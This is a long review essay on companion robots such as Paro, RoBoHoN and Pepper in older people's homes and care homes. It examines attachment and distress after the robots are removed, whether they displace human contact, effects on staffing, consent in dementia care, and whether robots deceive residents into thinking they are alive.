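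Most people recovered within a week, yet the group was lonelier two months later. Both findings can be true because the interviewers asked how long people had felt lonely because the robot was gone, while the questionnaire measured whether they felt lonely for any reason. Someone can stop missing a robot and still be lonelier than when they had it.

None of the participants said they regretted having had the robot. But the interviewers came from the team that had supplied it, and they asked whether participants felt "fortunate in having kept company with it", which few people would deny. The answers to a more open question, what the robot meant to them now, are more informative. One participant called it a brother, another a grandchild, and another "someone waiting at home". Two said it was nothing special. Another participant's daughter suspected that her mother was relieved it was gone,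 because she had worried about when it would next start talking.

### The resident who did not adapt

The only nursing-home resident in the group found losing the robot hardest. She was 83, had no relatives, and scored 27 on the cognitive test, as high as anyone in the group. She kept the robot for 120 days and said she could tell it anything. According to her caregiver, she had screamed every day before it came. She was quieter when she could talk to it, though staff realised this only once it had gone. After that she shouted more and more often, especially at night, and two months later she had still not got used to its absence.

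While she had the robot, she talked more to staff and other residents, but she also became more aggressive towards particular residents, as if she had a supporter in the room. When staff asked her a question, the robot sometimes answered for her. Her caregiver opposed bringing it back temporarily, fearing that taking it away again would make things worse.

She is the clearest example in these studies of lasting distress after a robot was removed, but nobody counted how often she shouted, either before the robot or after. It is therefore unclear whether she ended up worse than she was at first, or lost something that had been helping and went back to how she was. The home should perhaps never have borrowed the robot if it left her worse off, but should perhaps have kept it if she only went back to how she was.

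She was also the only participant with staff nearby day and night. Someone living alone could have had equally bad nights without anyone noticing.

### What the Osaka results leave open

The uncertainty about this resident applies to the whole group. Yamazaki and colleagues could not measure everyone's loneliness before the robot arrived, so the one-point rise could mean that removing the robot did harm, or only that its benefit had ended. The rise could also have had nothing to do with the robot, because at least the first five loans took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, when how much company people had could change from month to month. A control group would have helped to rule out that explanation.

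Figueroa and colleagues mention a care-home study with a better timetable. Its researchers observed residents before giving them a companion robot called Kabochan, then while they had it, after it was taken away, and after it was returned. Each period lasted eight weeks. Comparing the withdrawal period with the first period can show whether residents only lost the robot's benefits or ended up worse off than before they had it. But the study was about psychiatric symptoms and mental health, and Figueroa and colleagues point out that it did not report what participants thought of the robot.

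The Osaka sample may also be missing the most attached people. Of the 18 who joined, two withdrew, and three bought a robot of the same type when theirs was due to go back. Yamazaki and colleagues left out all five. If the three buyers would each have missed the robot for a month or more, the share of slow recoveries would rise from 3 in 13 (23%) to 6 in 16 (38%). But they may just have liked the robot and been able to afford the price of about 100,000 yen. Chance adds even more uncertainty, since three slow recoveries among 13 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 54%.

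Devotion to the robot during the loan did not reliably predict distress afterwards. One of the first five participants spent two months in hospital after a mild stroke, worried about the robot throughout, and asked the doctor to let her go home early. When the researchers later took it away, she was lonely for three days. Another told Figueroa and colleagues that she felt she had to rush home to it and apologise for being late, but she got used to its absence in about a week. A third said the robot was the only one who cared about her. She was lonely for more than a month, and after two months she still thought of it about seven times a day.

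### Eight short lessons from Pepper

A British study found much weaker attachment. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020), 14 healthy people aged 61 to 90 in two retirement villages met the humanoid robot Pepper twice a week for four weeks. At each session, Pepper spent five to eight minutes teaching them about the Seven Wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. The researchers also wanted to know whether a robot's displays of emotion deceive people, so Pepper expressed emotion through its voice and gestures in half of the sessions with ten of the participants. The other four met only a neutral Pepper.

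Average attachment was low to medium and did not change significantly over three measurements. Two people scored high, at about 4 out of 5, and both had interacted with the emotional version of the robot. Van Maris and colleagues had expected attachment to grow, but they first measured it after the fourth session, so it could have grown undetected during the first two weeks.

They suggest that older people may not be distressed if a robot like this breaks or goes away. The study hardly tested that, because participants answered the last questionnaire no more than about a week after the final lesson. They also went home with a photograph of themselves with Pepper and the researcher's contact details in case they wanted to see it again. This was considerate, but it would also have softened any loss. Four people, two of whom had scored low on attachment, said they would miss Pepper. They may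 have been thinking of the visits as much as the robot.

The most obvious reason for the difference from Osaka is how much time participants had with the robot. The eight lessons with Pepper totaled 40 to 64 minutes, while RoBoHoN was there from morning to night for weeks or months. The setting also differed. Pepper stayed in an experiment room, and in one village the researcher sat just behind the participant. RoBoHoN was in people's homes and greeted them when they came in.

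The teaching script probably also kept people from feeling close to Pepper. If a participant described a happy trip to Greece, the robot replied that it sounded nice and went on with the lesson. RoBoHoN's conversation was crude, but people could choose the subject, and some told it their troubles.

The participants differed too. Thirteen of the 14 who met Pepper had a partner and said they were not lonely, while nearly everyone in Osaka lived alone. The two teams also used different attachment questionnaires, so their scores are not directly comparable. Because the studies differed in so many ways, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

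### A month with Paro at home

Randall, Bennett and colleagues (2019), in *More than just friends*, lent Paro to ten American women aged 56 to 67 with clinical depression for four weeks. The women could use it as they liked, and sensors on its collar recorded activity around it. This gave them a lot of exposure to the robot in a private setting, but Paro cannot talk.

Four of the ten participants reported spending at least four hours with Paro on most days, which is more time in one day than the British participants spent with Pepper in a month. Three others spent less than 20 minutes a day or an hour a week with it. Women without pets used it significantly more than those with pets. Over the month, four of the ten began using the robot less and said it had become predictable and less interesting.

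Randall and colleagues concluded that companionship alone was not enough to keep many of the women using a robot at home. The women also wanted it to remind them about appointments and medicines, or to call for help. That seems fair, but the robot also had practical problems. Its battery lasted only two hours, and one woman stopped switching it on because she could not stand its cries.

Hours of use are also an unclear sign of how much someone needs the robot. Several women felt guilty when they neglected Paro, and one often picked it up because it "looked lonely". Another compared it to a dog that she didn't really want but couldn't bring herself to send to the pound. Her depression nevertheless eased considerably during the month. Across the group, symptoms of depression fell but loneliness did not. The study had no control group, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement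 was due to Paro and how much to their own regular visits and calls.

The women's first impressions did not reliably predict how they felt at the end. One saw no use for Paro beforehand, but grew attached to it within a week and still missed it months after it was taken away. Another was keen at first, but after its removal decided that it was no better than her talking teddy bear. This is a reason for caution about *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots*, in which some older people expected to miss their robot while others were ashamed to have one at home. Only seven of Randall and colleagues' ten participants came to the final discussion, and two of the others did not respond to repeated attempts to reach them. The researchers say this is common when depression worsens, so the results may leave out anyone badly affected by the removal.

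### Eighteen months, and a replacement

The longest follow-up, also from the Osaka group, is *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave RoBoHoN to five women aged 85 to 90 who had used it before and then spent two months without it. Their ages, diagnoses and test scores suggest they were the same five women Figueroa and colleagues described. All five used it for the full 18 months, and four wanted to keep it. The fifth had tired of its repetitive conversation.

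On a scale from 20 to 80, average loneliness fell from 43.2 before the robot returned to 36.0 after four months, and was 37.4 after eighteen. Nagata and colleagues say the early improvement did not last, but their scores look somewhat better than that, and each of the five women was less lonely at the end than at the start. However, the starting score came two months after they had lost the first robot. If that loss had made them lonelier, part of the improvement was only recovery from it. Symptoms of depression rose slightly on average, mostly because of one woman whose kidney disease was getting worse.

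A benefit can also fade while people still have the robot. Nagata and colleagues cite a study of Hyodol, a talking doll for isolated older people in South Korea, in which depression had improved after three months but not after six.

During the 18 months, the researchers replaced their customised robots with ordinary commercial ones that looked the same. Four of the women noticed no difference. The fifth was confused because the robot's count of days since its first activation had reset. Another woman had delusions about being persecuted by an imaginary animal, and she sometimes blamed the animal when her robot fell silent. Even a technical fault can frighten someone with psychosis. Nagata and colleagues recommend planning for both replacement and removal.

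RoBoHoN relies on remote servers to recognise speech, so every unit could lose the ability to converse at the same time if the company ended the service. None of these researchers followed older people through such a shutdown, though users of companion chatbots have experienced similar losses.

How much people lose when a robot is taken away also depends on what other contact they have. *Living with a robot at home* (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026) is a study of telepresence robots in five Canadian care homes. Relatives could make video visits through the robots and steer them around the room. After the robots were taken away, one resident with dementia said, "I have a friend and he left." Another had enjoyed the same kind of visits but expected no change in his life, because he could still phone his family. These were not companion robots, and the first resident also said he had liked seeing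 people through the machine, so some of what he missed was probably human company.

### Escalating use and neglect of people

Researchers have studied distress after removal more than any other sign of dependency, though only through interviews and short questionnaires. They have measured use less well. Figueroa and colleagues' robots recorded thousands of sounds, but most of those they checked came from the television, so they counted only sounds made when the camera detected a large face turned towards the robot. The five women averaged between 84 and 285 counted utterances a day, but a check of 114 recordings suggested that about four in ten were not addressed to the robot. During the 18-month loan, the researchers lost access to usage records when they changed the robots.

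These figures show that some people used a robot heavily for weeks or months. Nobody tested whether their use escalated, meaning that they needed more and more time with the robot to get the same comfort.

There is even less evidence about how attachment to a robot affects judgement. The woman who asked to leave hospital early because she was worried about her robot may have been putting it before her own health. But she had also been away from home for weeks, and many patients in that position ask to leave. No researcher measured whether attachment influenced decisions like hers.

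These researchers also did not count visits, phone calls or conversations before, during and after a loan. Yamazaki and colleagues found that participants were less comfortable with people than with the robot, but without earlier scores they could not tell whether the robot had caused this. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a controlled study that did measure social isolation. The study divided 60 older people living alone between a care robot group and a control group for two months, and found significant effects on isolation, loneliness and depression. The review counts this among the positive findings, but two months is a short time for a habit of avoiding people to develop.

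The individual accounts mostly describe more contact with people. Nine of the ten American women used Paro with others. In Osaka, one formerly shy woman said she had become more open and had stayed that way after the robot was taken away. The woman who called the robot the only one who cared about her had, her daughter said, never let others into her home before moving to her current flat. With the robot there, she began inviting neighbours in for tea to see it. After it was gone, a neighbour who thought she would be lonely lent her a talking, animal-shaped thermometer.

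## Observation in care homes: does the robot replace human contact?

In care homes, researchers could sit in the lounge and watch, whereas nobody counted the visits or conversations of people who borrowed robots at home. A robot can reduce a resident's human contact in two ways. She may prefer the robot and withdraw from people, or the home may give her less time with carers because the robot seems to keep her content. Withdrawing is at least her own choice, but if her carers stop coming, she may not know why. Researchers also look for withdrawal among chatbot users, but most of those users have no institution deciding how much company they get.

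### Residents around a shared robot

Most observers saw the robot get people to talk to each other, an effect called social mediation, rather than withdraw. In an early example, Kidd, Taggart and Turkle (2006) compared a working Paro with one that was switched off. According to *The Paro robot seal as a social mediator for healthy users* (Wood, Sharkey and colleagues, 2015), the 23 residents in that study reported more interaction with other people when the seal was on. They were also more sociable when more people were around, including carers and the experimenters, so some of the sociability probably came from the visitors' presence.

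Robinson and colleagues compared the robot seal Paro with a care facility's resident dog during the Auckland trial in which loneliness fell, *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*. Observers noted each instance of talking or stroking in group sessions with Paro and in the facility's general activities, which the dog sometimes attended. Both the seal and the dog enlivened the group, but residents talked to and touched the seal more, and more of them joined in conversation about it.

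This comparison favours the seal because Paro was the focus of its sessions, whereas a dog in the room during a quiz had to share residents' attention with the quiz. Some of the extra talk was also addressed to the seal. The conversation about the seal is better evidence that it encouraged human contact, because residents were talking with each other or with staff.

The effect was much weaker when nobody organised an activity around the robot. In *Social Shaping of Interactions between Older Adults and the Seal-Like Robot PARO*, Chang, Šabanović and Huber (2013) left Paro on a table in the lobby or activity area of an American nursing home, where anyone could use it, for an hour two or three times a week over three months. They recorded, minute by minute, who looked at Paro, talked about it, petted it or held it. An average of 47 people were present during each session, about nine of them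 residents and more than half staff. About nine people looked at Paro, six talked about it and three petted it. Someone held it only about once every three or four sessions.

Residents, staff and visitors all usually ignored the seal. Some residents could not see or hear well enough to notice it. One woman passed it for weeks on her rehabilitation walks before she spotted it near the end of the study and was delighted. Another, who liked it from the start, became upset when she could not work out what it was looking at, and asked whether it was angry with her.

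The livelier moments with Paro usually began with another person. A resident with late-stage dementia and severe hearing loss took no interest in the seal until staff showed her how to pet it. Her family later encouraged her too, and she began discussing it with the others at the table, who then tried it themselves. On another day, a newcomer watched a resident chatting to the seal and told her, "You are a nut!" After the resident left, the newcomer asked the staff about the seal, then went over and asked it where it came from.

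Paro gave people in these scenes something to talk about, but the residents noticed it because other people drew their attention to it. Chang and colleagues did not count conversations when Paro was absent, so we can't tell whether the six people who talked about it in a typical session were talking more than usual or only talking about something different.

The same researchers also filmed therapist-led sessions. *Situated Analysis of Interactions*, by Chang, Šabanović and Huber, describes a 40-minute group held once a week for eight weeks. Ten residents with dementia could attend, but only three came consistently. The researchers timed how long people touched or talked to the seal, talked to each other and talked to the therapist. The total time spent touching and talking rose over the eight weeks, apart from a slight drop in the last two sessions. The camera was pointed at whoever had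 the seal, so it missed much of what the others were doing, including conversations between residents on the far side of the circle.

At first the therapist put Paro, a robotic seal, in the middle of a table, and the residents either ignored it or looked at it without reaching for it. They responded once she began carrying it from one person to the next and asking questions about it. The setting also mattered. One woman had sat beside the same neighbour more than three times without speaking to her, but talked to her continually when the group met outdoors. The session with the most spontaneous conversation between neighbours was the only one attended by a particularly talkative and funny resident, so a sociable person may be better than Paro at getting residents to talk to each other.

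The therapists thought Paro worked better one to one. They used it to coax a resident out of bed, and to calm another who screamed when the housekeeper changed her sheets. These uses may be kind and sensible, but they give residents little chance to talk to each other, and observers in the day room cannot see them.

For *Mood and behavioural effects of social robots in conversation situations* (2025), Okabe, Sakane and colleagues filmed ten pairs, each a resident and a member of staff, talking for 20 minutes with the robotic dog Aibo present and for 20 minutes without it. They measured how long each person spoke, how often the speakers took turns and how deep the conversation went. Both residents and staff were in a better mood after talking with Aibo there. But the conversation was shallower and the staff spoke for less time, while the residents spoke for about as long either way.

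So residents enjoyed the visit more but heard less from the carer. Okabe and colleagues suggest using Aibo as a psychological support for both residents and carers, which is reasonable if their usual conversation is strained. It would be a poor choice for a resident whose only serious talk of the day is with that carer. The study can't show whether the talk would deepen again once Aibo became familiar, because it had only ten pairs and one conversation in each condition.

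### Strangers in a laboratory

Wood and colleagues tried to isolate the robot's contribution by studying it outside the care home. They put 114 women, with an average age of 24, into 57 pairs of strangers. They randomly assigned 21 pairs to a working Paro, 19 to a switched-off Paro and 17 to a robotic toy dinosaur called Pleo. Each pair had ten minutes alone with the robot and a form for evaluating it together. Each woman then privately rated the conversation and her partner on scales from 1 to 7.

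Only one of the ten measures differed significantly between the working seal and the switched-off one. Women with the working seal rated the interaction 0.46 points more positive, with a *p*-value of 0.049 and a confidence interval that starts at zero. They did not feel significantly more comfortable, closer to their partner or more eager to meet her again. If the seal's motor made no difference, ten independent measures would still have about a 40% chance of producing at least one result this strong. The ten measures overlap, so the real chance is probably somewhat lower, but one borderline result is weak evidence.

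Wood and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a working Paro is a better ice-breaker than a switched-off one. Their evidence that it is better than the dinosaur is a little stronger. Women with the working seal enjoyed their partner's company more than women with the dinosaur did, and felt more similar to her. But women with the switched-off seal also felt more similar to their partner than the dinosaur group did, so the fur may have mattered more than the electronics, as it perhaps did for agitation in the large Australian trial.

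The experiment also lacked a group with no robot. Every pair had an odd object in front of them and a form to fill in together, which is a good ice-breaker, so the working seal could add only a little. Hidden cameras filmed the pairs, but the published results cover only the questionnaires, and the footage might show differences that they missed.

### Where the cameras were

Nearly all of this research is about people sharing a robot, usually in a room where others are already sitting, partly because filming in a lounge is easier and more respectful of residents' privacy than filming in a bedroom. *Playful framings of social robots in dementia care* (Iversen, Persson and Redmalm, 2024) analyses 211 minutes of video of robotic cats and dogs in two Swedish care homes. The researchers filmed when carers suggested it, often when residents were together in a shared area. The recordings are therefore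 useful for studying how sociable use works, but they are poor evidence of how common it is.

In one recording, a resident sang to a robotic dog and asked another resident, who had just joined the table, whether the dog was hers. The newcomer refused to answer "such stupid questions". The carer changed the subject to dogs that people had once owned, and the newcomer said she had never had one. The conversation then improved, helped by the researcher's admission that she kept pet rats, which horrified everyone. The robot gave the residents something to talk about, but it also led to a quarrel that a carer had to resolve.

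If that carer had been busy, the dog might have worsened relations between the two women. Residents' different attitudes to the robots caused trouble in five of the 20 episodes that Iversen and colleagues examined in detail, and in two of those five the carers gave up trying to make the encounter playful.

### The resident who took Paro to her room

The most detailed account of apparent withdrawal is in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), by the ethnographer James Wright. A resident with dementia, whom he calls Ito, was fond of animals and formed a strong bond with Paro. She wanted to eat with it and take it back to her room to be alone, and she spoke to people less often. Some care staff thought the seal was good for her because it stimulated her. Others found the relationship distasteful and worried that Paro was making her dementia worse by encouraging her to retreat "into her own world".

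Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, objects that the staff and Wright judged Ito's behaviour without knowing how she experienced the home. A care home can be noisy, bright and full of people the resident did not choose. Ito may have found it overwhelming, and Paro may have soothed her or given her a polite excuse to leave. Hundt suggests that some residents have undiagnosed autism, and that an intense interest and time alone can be a relief to them. If this was true of Ito, taking Paro away and pressing her to socialise would deprive her of something that helped.

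Hundt never met Ito and concedes that the explanation may not fit any particular resident in the book. The objection is still useful because the staff's worry rested on the assumption that more company is always better. Ito's dementia may also have been getting worse, in which case she might have retreated to her room that season even without the seal.

Choosing between these explanations would have required a record of how much time Ito spent with others before Paro came, whether she seemed calmer or unhappier alone with it, and whether she came back to the lounge when Paro was unavailable. Her case shows that a resident can leave human company with a pet robot, but not that the robot caused her to leave or that she was worse off for leaving. One case also can't show how many residents behave this way. In the Cornwall trial, some residents kept a robotic cat or dog day and night, but the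 researchers did not record how much human company those residents had.

### Robots that need looking after

A home might also use the robot as a reason to send fewer people to residents. The ethnographers found a lot of interest in doing this, but also practical obstacles.

Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home he calls Sakura, observing how staff worked before, during and after the home's use of Paro, the talking humanoid Pepper and a lifting robot called Hug. He told the anthropologist Jason Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that staff had to clean, store, maintain, update and move the robots. This took time they might have spent talking with residents, and the distance between staff and residents grew.

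This kind of displacement is less obvious because the home had not decided that residents needed less company. The staff just had another task. A home that counted only the minutes Paro kept a resident occupied would record a saving in staff time, even if staff spent as many minutes finding, charging and wiping down the robot.

The care workers resisted Hug, the lifting machine, the most. They wanted to lift residents with their own hands, even though more than 80% of them had back pain, and they said the machine treated people like luggage. Hundt adds that moving someone from bed to chair is also a time for jokes and gossip, and that the machine would remove some of this. The workers did not object to technology in general. They used iPads to keep records, and the home eventually bought robotic vacuum cleaners, which took over a job that nobody wanted.

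*AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (Gulf Today, 2026) describes a similar scene from a recent visit to Japan. Someone had to reboot a Pepper robot before it could lead an exercise class. A human handler then stood beside it doing the same movements, so the home still needed a person to run the class.

Paro needs a person too, though for a different reason. Martin Chevallier observed a two-week trial of the robot in a public care home near Paris, after spending two weeks getting to know the residents and staff. Medical Xpress' *Exploring the potential of the seal-like Paro robot* (2022) reports that putting the seal on someone's lap was often not enough. Some residents ignored it, and others were afraid it would bite. Low-ranking carers with little formal education made the sessions work by talking, guiding residents' hands and adjusting to each resident's reaction.

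One man asked the seal's name and did not catch the answer. A carer who knew about his life suggested the name of his old dog, Stump, and the man pulled the seal closer and hugged it. A woman who twice refused to have Paro on her lap agreed to stroke it when a carer held it against his own chest. In both cases, the resident had the attention of a carer who knew how to approach them. Chevallier concludes that care robots cannot make up for a lack of carers, because carers need time to use the robots well.

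A Danish home without that time had more or less stopped using its robots. When Simone Felding began five months of fieldwork in the dementia home, which had about 60 residents, she could not find any robots. Felding, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) report in *The Woman with the Dog* that experienced staff eventually helped her find them in residents' closets, an attic storeroom and a locked office. One of the home's two Paros had broken after a resident spilled cocoa on it and someone put it in a washing machine. The other would not switch on. More than 400 Danish nursing homes bought Paros in the late 2000s, and most of those seals are now reportedly unused.

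Felding began carrying the cheaper robotic cats and dogs round the home herself. Two women laughed and chatted when they heard the dog bark. A man who thought Felding was meowing asked her irritably whether she could say anything else. Residents who enjoyed the robots were also getting a visitor with hours to spare. The staff did not have that time, and a nurses' strike and the Covid-19 pandemic had made the usual shortage worse.

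Two members of staff were visibly disappointed when Felding told them that the robots did not work without someone to help. They had hoped the robots would make up for missing employees, which they said "was kind of the whole point." Similar hopes exist in the Netherlands, where animal-shaped robots have come into elder care to address both loneliness and staff shortages, according to Ahlin in *Tinkering with Robotic Care*. Those two purposes can conflict, because a robot relieves a shortage only if staff spend less time with residents, and a lonely resident may need that time.

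The ethnographies suggest that robots are unlikely to replace human contact entirely, because a carer has to stay while the resident uses the robot. But they probably make this seem more general than it is. In the large Australian trial and in Cornwall, some residents occupied themselves with a robot while no carer was with them. A busy home can most easily leave these residents alone, because the robot works for them. The Danish home stored its robots in a cupboard, so they could not replace human contact there, but another home might give each resident a $110 robot cat and cut back its afternoon rounds.

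### Counting the staff

If robots led homes to cut staff, employment figures might show it. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes, 26% of which had some kind of robot. Homes with robots had more staff, but they were also larger and more likely to have a human resources manager, so simply comparing staff numbers could be misleading.

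The researchers therefore made use of differences in government subsidies. Some prefectures planned to subsidise many robots per nursing home and others few or none, apparently for reasons unrelated to local staffing problems. Where a home happened to be thus affected its chance of having a robot. If the subsidies influenced staffing only through robots, comparing homes by the generosity of their prefecture reveals the robots' effect. By this method, having a robot increased the number of care workers by 28% and the number of nurses by 39%. (Eggleston and colleagues read these percentages straight off a logarithmic scale, and exact conversion gives 32% and 47%.)

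The increases are surprisingly large. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase is about 12 more people, which is a lot to attribute to equipment that prefectures subsidised by at most about $1,000 per robot. The simple comparison had found only 4% more care workers, which was not statistically significant, and 7% more nurses. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that the simple comparison understates the effect because homes that struggle to hire are keener to buy robots. They may be right, but if the generous prefectures also helped their care homes in ways the researchers could not measure, the larger estimates would include the effect of that help too.

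More employees also does not necessarily mean more care. The whole increase was among workers on non-regular contracts, who are often part-time. If a home replaces one full-time carer with two half-time ones, it has more employees, but residents get the same hours of care from people they may know less well. The survey did not record hours, and Eggleston and colleagues leave open whether staffing per resident rose or fell. They did find that homes with robots were less likely to report trouble keeping staff, which should help residents get care from people they know.

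These results provide very little evidence about companion robots, because the staffing estimates cover robots of any type and mostly reflect those not designed for companionship. The most common type was the monitoring robot, which detects whether someone has got out of bed or fallen, and 14.9% of homes had one. Another 7.7% had robots for lifting or moving residents. Only 2.8%, or about 24 homes, had communication robots, which are meant for comfort and interaction.

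Different kinds of care robot affect human contact in different ways. A lifting robot takes over a physical task, and the carer may use the saved effort to chat with the resident, whereas a companion robot takes over some of the chatting. Monitoring robots can also reduce contact. In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 32% of workers who had used them said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. Some residents may have slept better as a result, while others may have missed the company.

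A later study by some of the same researchers found that residents of homes with robots had fewer pressure ulcers and that staff restrained them less often. This is some evidence that care had not deteriorated, though better-run homes may be more likely to buy robots. Neither measure shows whether anyone spent time talking with residents.

Nobody appears to have measured how many minutes of human contact a care-home resident has per day before and after a companion robot arrives. Okabe and colleagues timed speech within a 20-minute conversation, Chang and colleagues logged what happened around a table for an hour, and Eggleston and colleagues counted employees. Suppose a resident gains a sociable half-hour with the seal in the lounge, but staff stop looking in on her in the evening because they think she is now well occupied. An observer in the lounge would record an improvement and the number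 of employees would stay the same, so neither measure would detect the lost evening visits.

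## Consent and deception when the user has dementia

Care home residents seldom ask for a companion robot. A researcher, relative or staff member usually decides to offer one, often to someone who cannot say what it is. It may then be unclear whether the resident has agreed to have the robot, and whether it is wrong to let them believe it is alive.

### Permission in the trials

In the large Australian trial of the robotic seal Paro, Moyle and colleagues obtained written consent from residents who could give it, and from the next of kin of those who could not. The three groups' average scores on a cognitive test were between 6.5 and 8.3 out of 30, so relatives probably signed for most residents. Research assistants also asked each resident for verbal agreement at every session with a seal.

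Of the 459 residents who had joined with their own or a relative's consent, 32 dropped out before the trial began, some because they refused and others because they were unavailable. The researchers counted the two groups together. Residents with the working seal later missed about four of their 30 sessions on average, and some of those absences may have been refusals. A separate count of refusals would show how often residents turned down a seal that a relative had accepted for them.

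Other researchers made different choices about who should consent. Kidd, Taggart and Turkle, who compared a working Paro with a switched-off one, asked families to consent for residents with low cognitive function. The Osaka researchers who lent out the talking robot RoBoHoN in a pilot study got consent from both the participants and their families. This suited people with milder impairments, who could still speak for themselves but might need a relative's help with the robot and its removal.

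If a resident lacks the capacity to decide about a robot, a relative or legal representative may give proxy consent. Assent is the resident's own agreement, in words or behaviour, when the robot is used. Dissent is the resident's refusal, such as saying no, turning away or pushing the robot away.

Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, interviewed 20 clinicians and researchers in Switzerland, Italy and Germany about how proxies should decide. The interviewees said a proxy should know what the device does and choose what the patient would have wanted. Most also favoured advance directives, in which people state their wishes while they still have capacity. One gave the example of deciding in advance whether to be tracked, so that others could find you if you got lost in a forest.

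Asking for consent before someone develops dementia works better for a tracking device than for a robotic seal like Paro. Most people can imagine being lost, but few can predict whether they will enjoy holding a robot in ten years. Even the depressed American women who borrowed Paro for a month often felt differently about it by the end, and they didn't have to imagine having dementia.

### The seal on Wednesday and on Friday

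Suppose a daughter has agreed that her mother, who has severe dementia, may have Paro three times a week. On Wednesday the mother pushes it away, and on Friday she hugs it.

The daughter's consent allows staff to offer the seal, but it does not oblige her mother to accept it, so on Wednesday they should take it away. They should also try to find out why she doesn't want it. She may dislike the seal, or she may be in pain, want her tea or resent the interruption, as some of the angry residents in the Australian trial did.

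The staff can offer the seal again on Friday, because the mother may have been refusing it only for that afternoon. A clinician interviewed by Wangmo and colleagues said that people with dementia can decide only for the present moment, but that others must still respect any dislike they express then. The mother's hug on Friday is assent to holding the seal that day. If she pushes it away on several more visits, or becomes distressed when she sees it, the staff should stop bringing it and tell the daughter, because continuing would mean asking until she gives in.

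On Monday she may do neither, and let the seal lie in her lap while she looks out of the window. Deusdad (2024), in *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, notes that people now use non-verbal signs to judge whether someone has consented, and warns that indifference or incomprehension is not clear acceptance. It is not clear refusal either, so a carer could lift the seal off and see whether the mother reaches for it.

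The decision is harder if the mother once said she would be mortified to end up cuddling a toy. Most of the clinicians wanted earlier wishes to guide later care but would let present distress override earlier consent. Here, though, present pleasure conflicts with an earlier refusal. An earlier refusal of surgery deserves great weight because surgery is dangerous and cannot be undone. Cuddling a toy is harmless and can stop at any moment, which is a reason to give more weight to what she enjoys now.

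Her daughter may still find it painful to watch. *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people* (Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues, 2020) mentions a resident's son who said his father was not the type to cuddle a soft toy. He may have been protecting his father's dignity or his own memory of him, and a proxy can easily confuse the two.

### Outside research

In ordinary care, a carer may put a robotic cat on a resident's lap as she would a blanket, and record nothing. Koh and colleagues interviewed 22 staff and managers in Irish nursing homes, who cared about residents' autonomy but spoke of it mostly as finding the right person for the pet. They considered whether a resident had liked animals, and which ones. One said it was fine if someone did not want to engage.

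This informality is partly reasonable. Care homes don't ask families to sign a form before a resident joins a sing-along. Researchers need formal consent because they film people, question them and randomly assign them to treatments, largely for the benefit of others. A carer who offers a resident a robotic cat is usually trying to help that resident.

A resident's refusals are easily missed if nobody records them. If Wednesday's carer does not write down that she pushed the robot cat away, Thursday's carer will offer it again, and nobody will notice that she has refused it six times. Researchers at least answer to an ethics committee, although Deusdad points out that they have not gone back after their projects ended to study the ethical consequences.

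### The case against the illusion

Even a resident who hugs the seal every time may be doing so because she thinks it is alive. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that lonely older people can benefit much from a robot pet only if they mistake it, consciously or not, for a real animal. He held that people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and that it is unethical to design a product that encourages them to fail in that duty.

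Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, extended this to care robots in general. They argue that a robot cannot care about anyone, because it does not share the frailty and mortality that make tears or a held hand the right response to suffering, so anyone who feels loved by a robot is mistaken. They call failing to see the world as it is a minor moral failure, but give more weight to people's desire to be loved and not merely to believe that they are. Most people would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that simulated a better life, however happy it made them. Sparrow and Sparrow therefore hold that a robot that makes someone happy through a false belief has not made her better off, and that anyone who sets out to make her happy this way is treating her as an object to be managed, even if the aim is her happiness.

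The duty to see the world as it is has little force here, because people can have a duty only if they are able to fulfil it, and a woman with severe dementia may be unable to remember that the seal is a machine. If anyone has a duty here, it is the people who give her the robot, since Sparrow and Sparrow also think it bad to keep someone else deceived.

The argument about wellbeing is better, and it is most persuasive against a home where robots have replaced the carers and a resident believes that a robot loves her. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) imagines a future in which robots provide all the care, and argues it would be a dystopia even if the residents were happy, because welfare also has objective elements.

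But the argument works only if the benefit comes from the false belief. A resident may just want something soft and heavy to hold, which Paro is. In the Australian trial, agitation also seemed to fall with the switched-off seal, though the estimate was uncertain and some residents may have thought the seal was asleep. Sparrow and Sparrow accept that people who are not deceived may enjoy a robot, but they compare this to enjoying an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant but no substitute for company. That seems about right for many residents, and giving them a robot on those terms seems no more objectionable than giving them a room with a view.

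### Deception that nobody intended

Some philosophers deny that Paro deceives anyone. Sorell and Draper argued in 2017 that deception requires someone to create a false belief on purpose, and Paro's makers never meant people to take it for a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, reply that deception depends on whether someone ends up with a false belief, even if nobody intended it. The viceroy butterfly is safe for birds to eat, but it has the markings of an inedible species and fools them without intending to. Similarly, manufacturers make baby dolls for children, but some people with dementia take one for a real baby, try to feed it and give up their own bed for it.

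Sharkey and Sharkey therefore judge deception by its likely effects, regardless of intent. *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, from 2021, similarly focuses on the recipient and recommends more attention to long-term consequences. The risks Sharkey and Sharkey list include older people neglecting other people for the robot, worrying about it or following bad advice from it. Relatives may also visit less because they think the robot is company enough. Sharkey and Sharkey had warned in an earlier paper, which Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021) quote in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, that robots cannot adequately replace human love and attention but that people may use them that way anyway.

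The advantage of this approach is that researchers can check for harm. One of the Irish interviewees described a resident who kept getting up to fetch milk for her robotic pet. She could not walk to the kitchen safely on her own, and she grew irritated when staff stopped her. She could have broken a hip because of a false belief, even though nobody had set out to deceive her. Another interviewee feared that a resident might become distressed because the robotic pet never ate or drank, and wanted staff to introduce it as a robot where possible.

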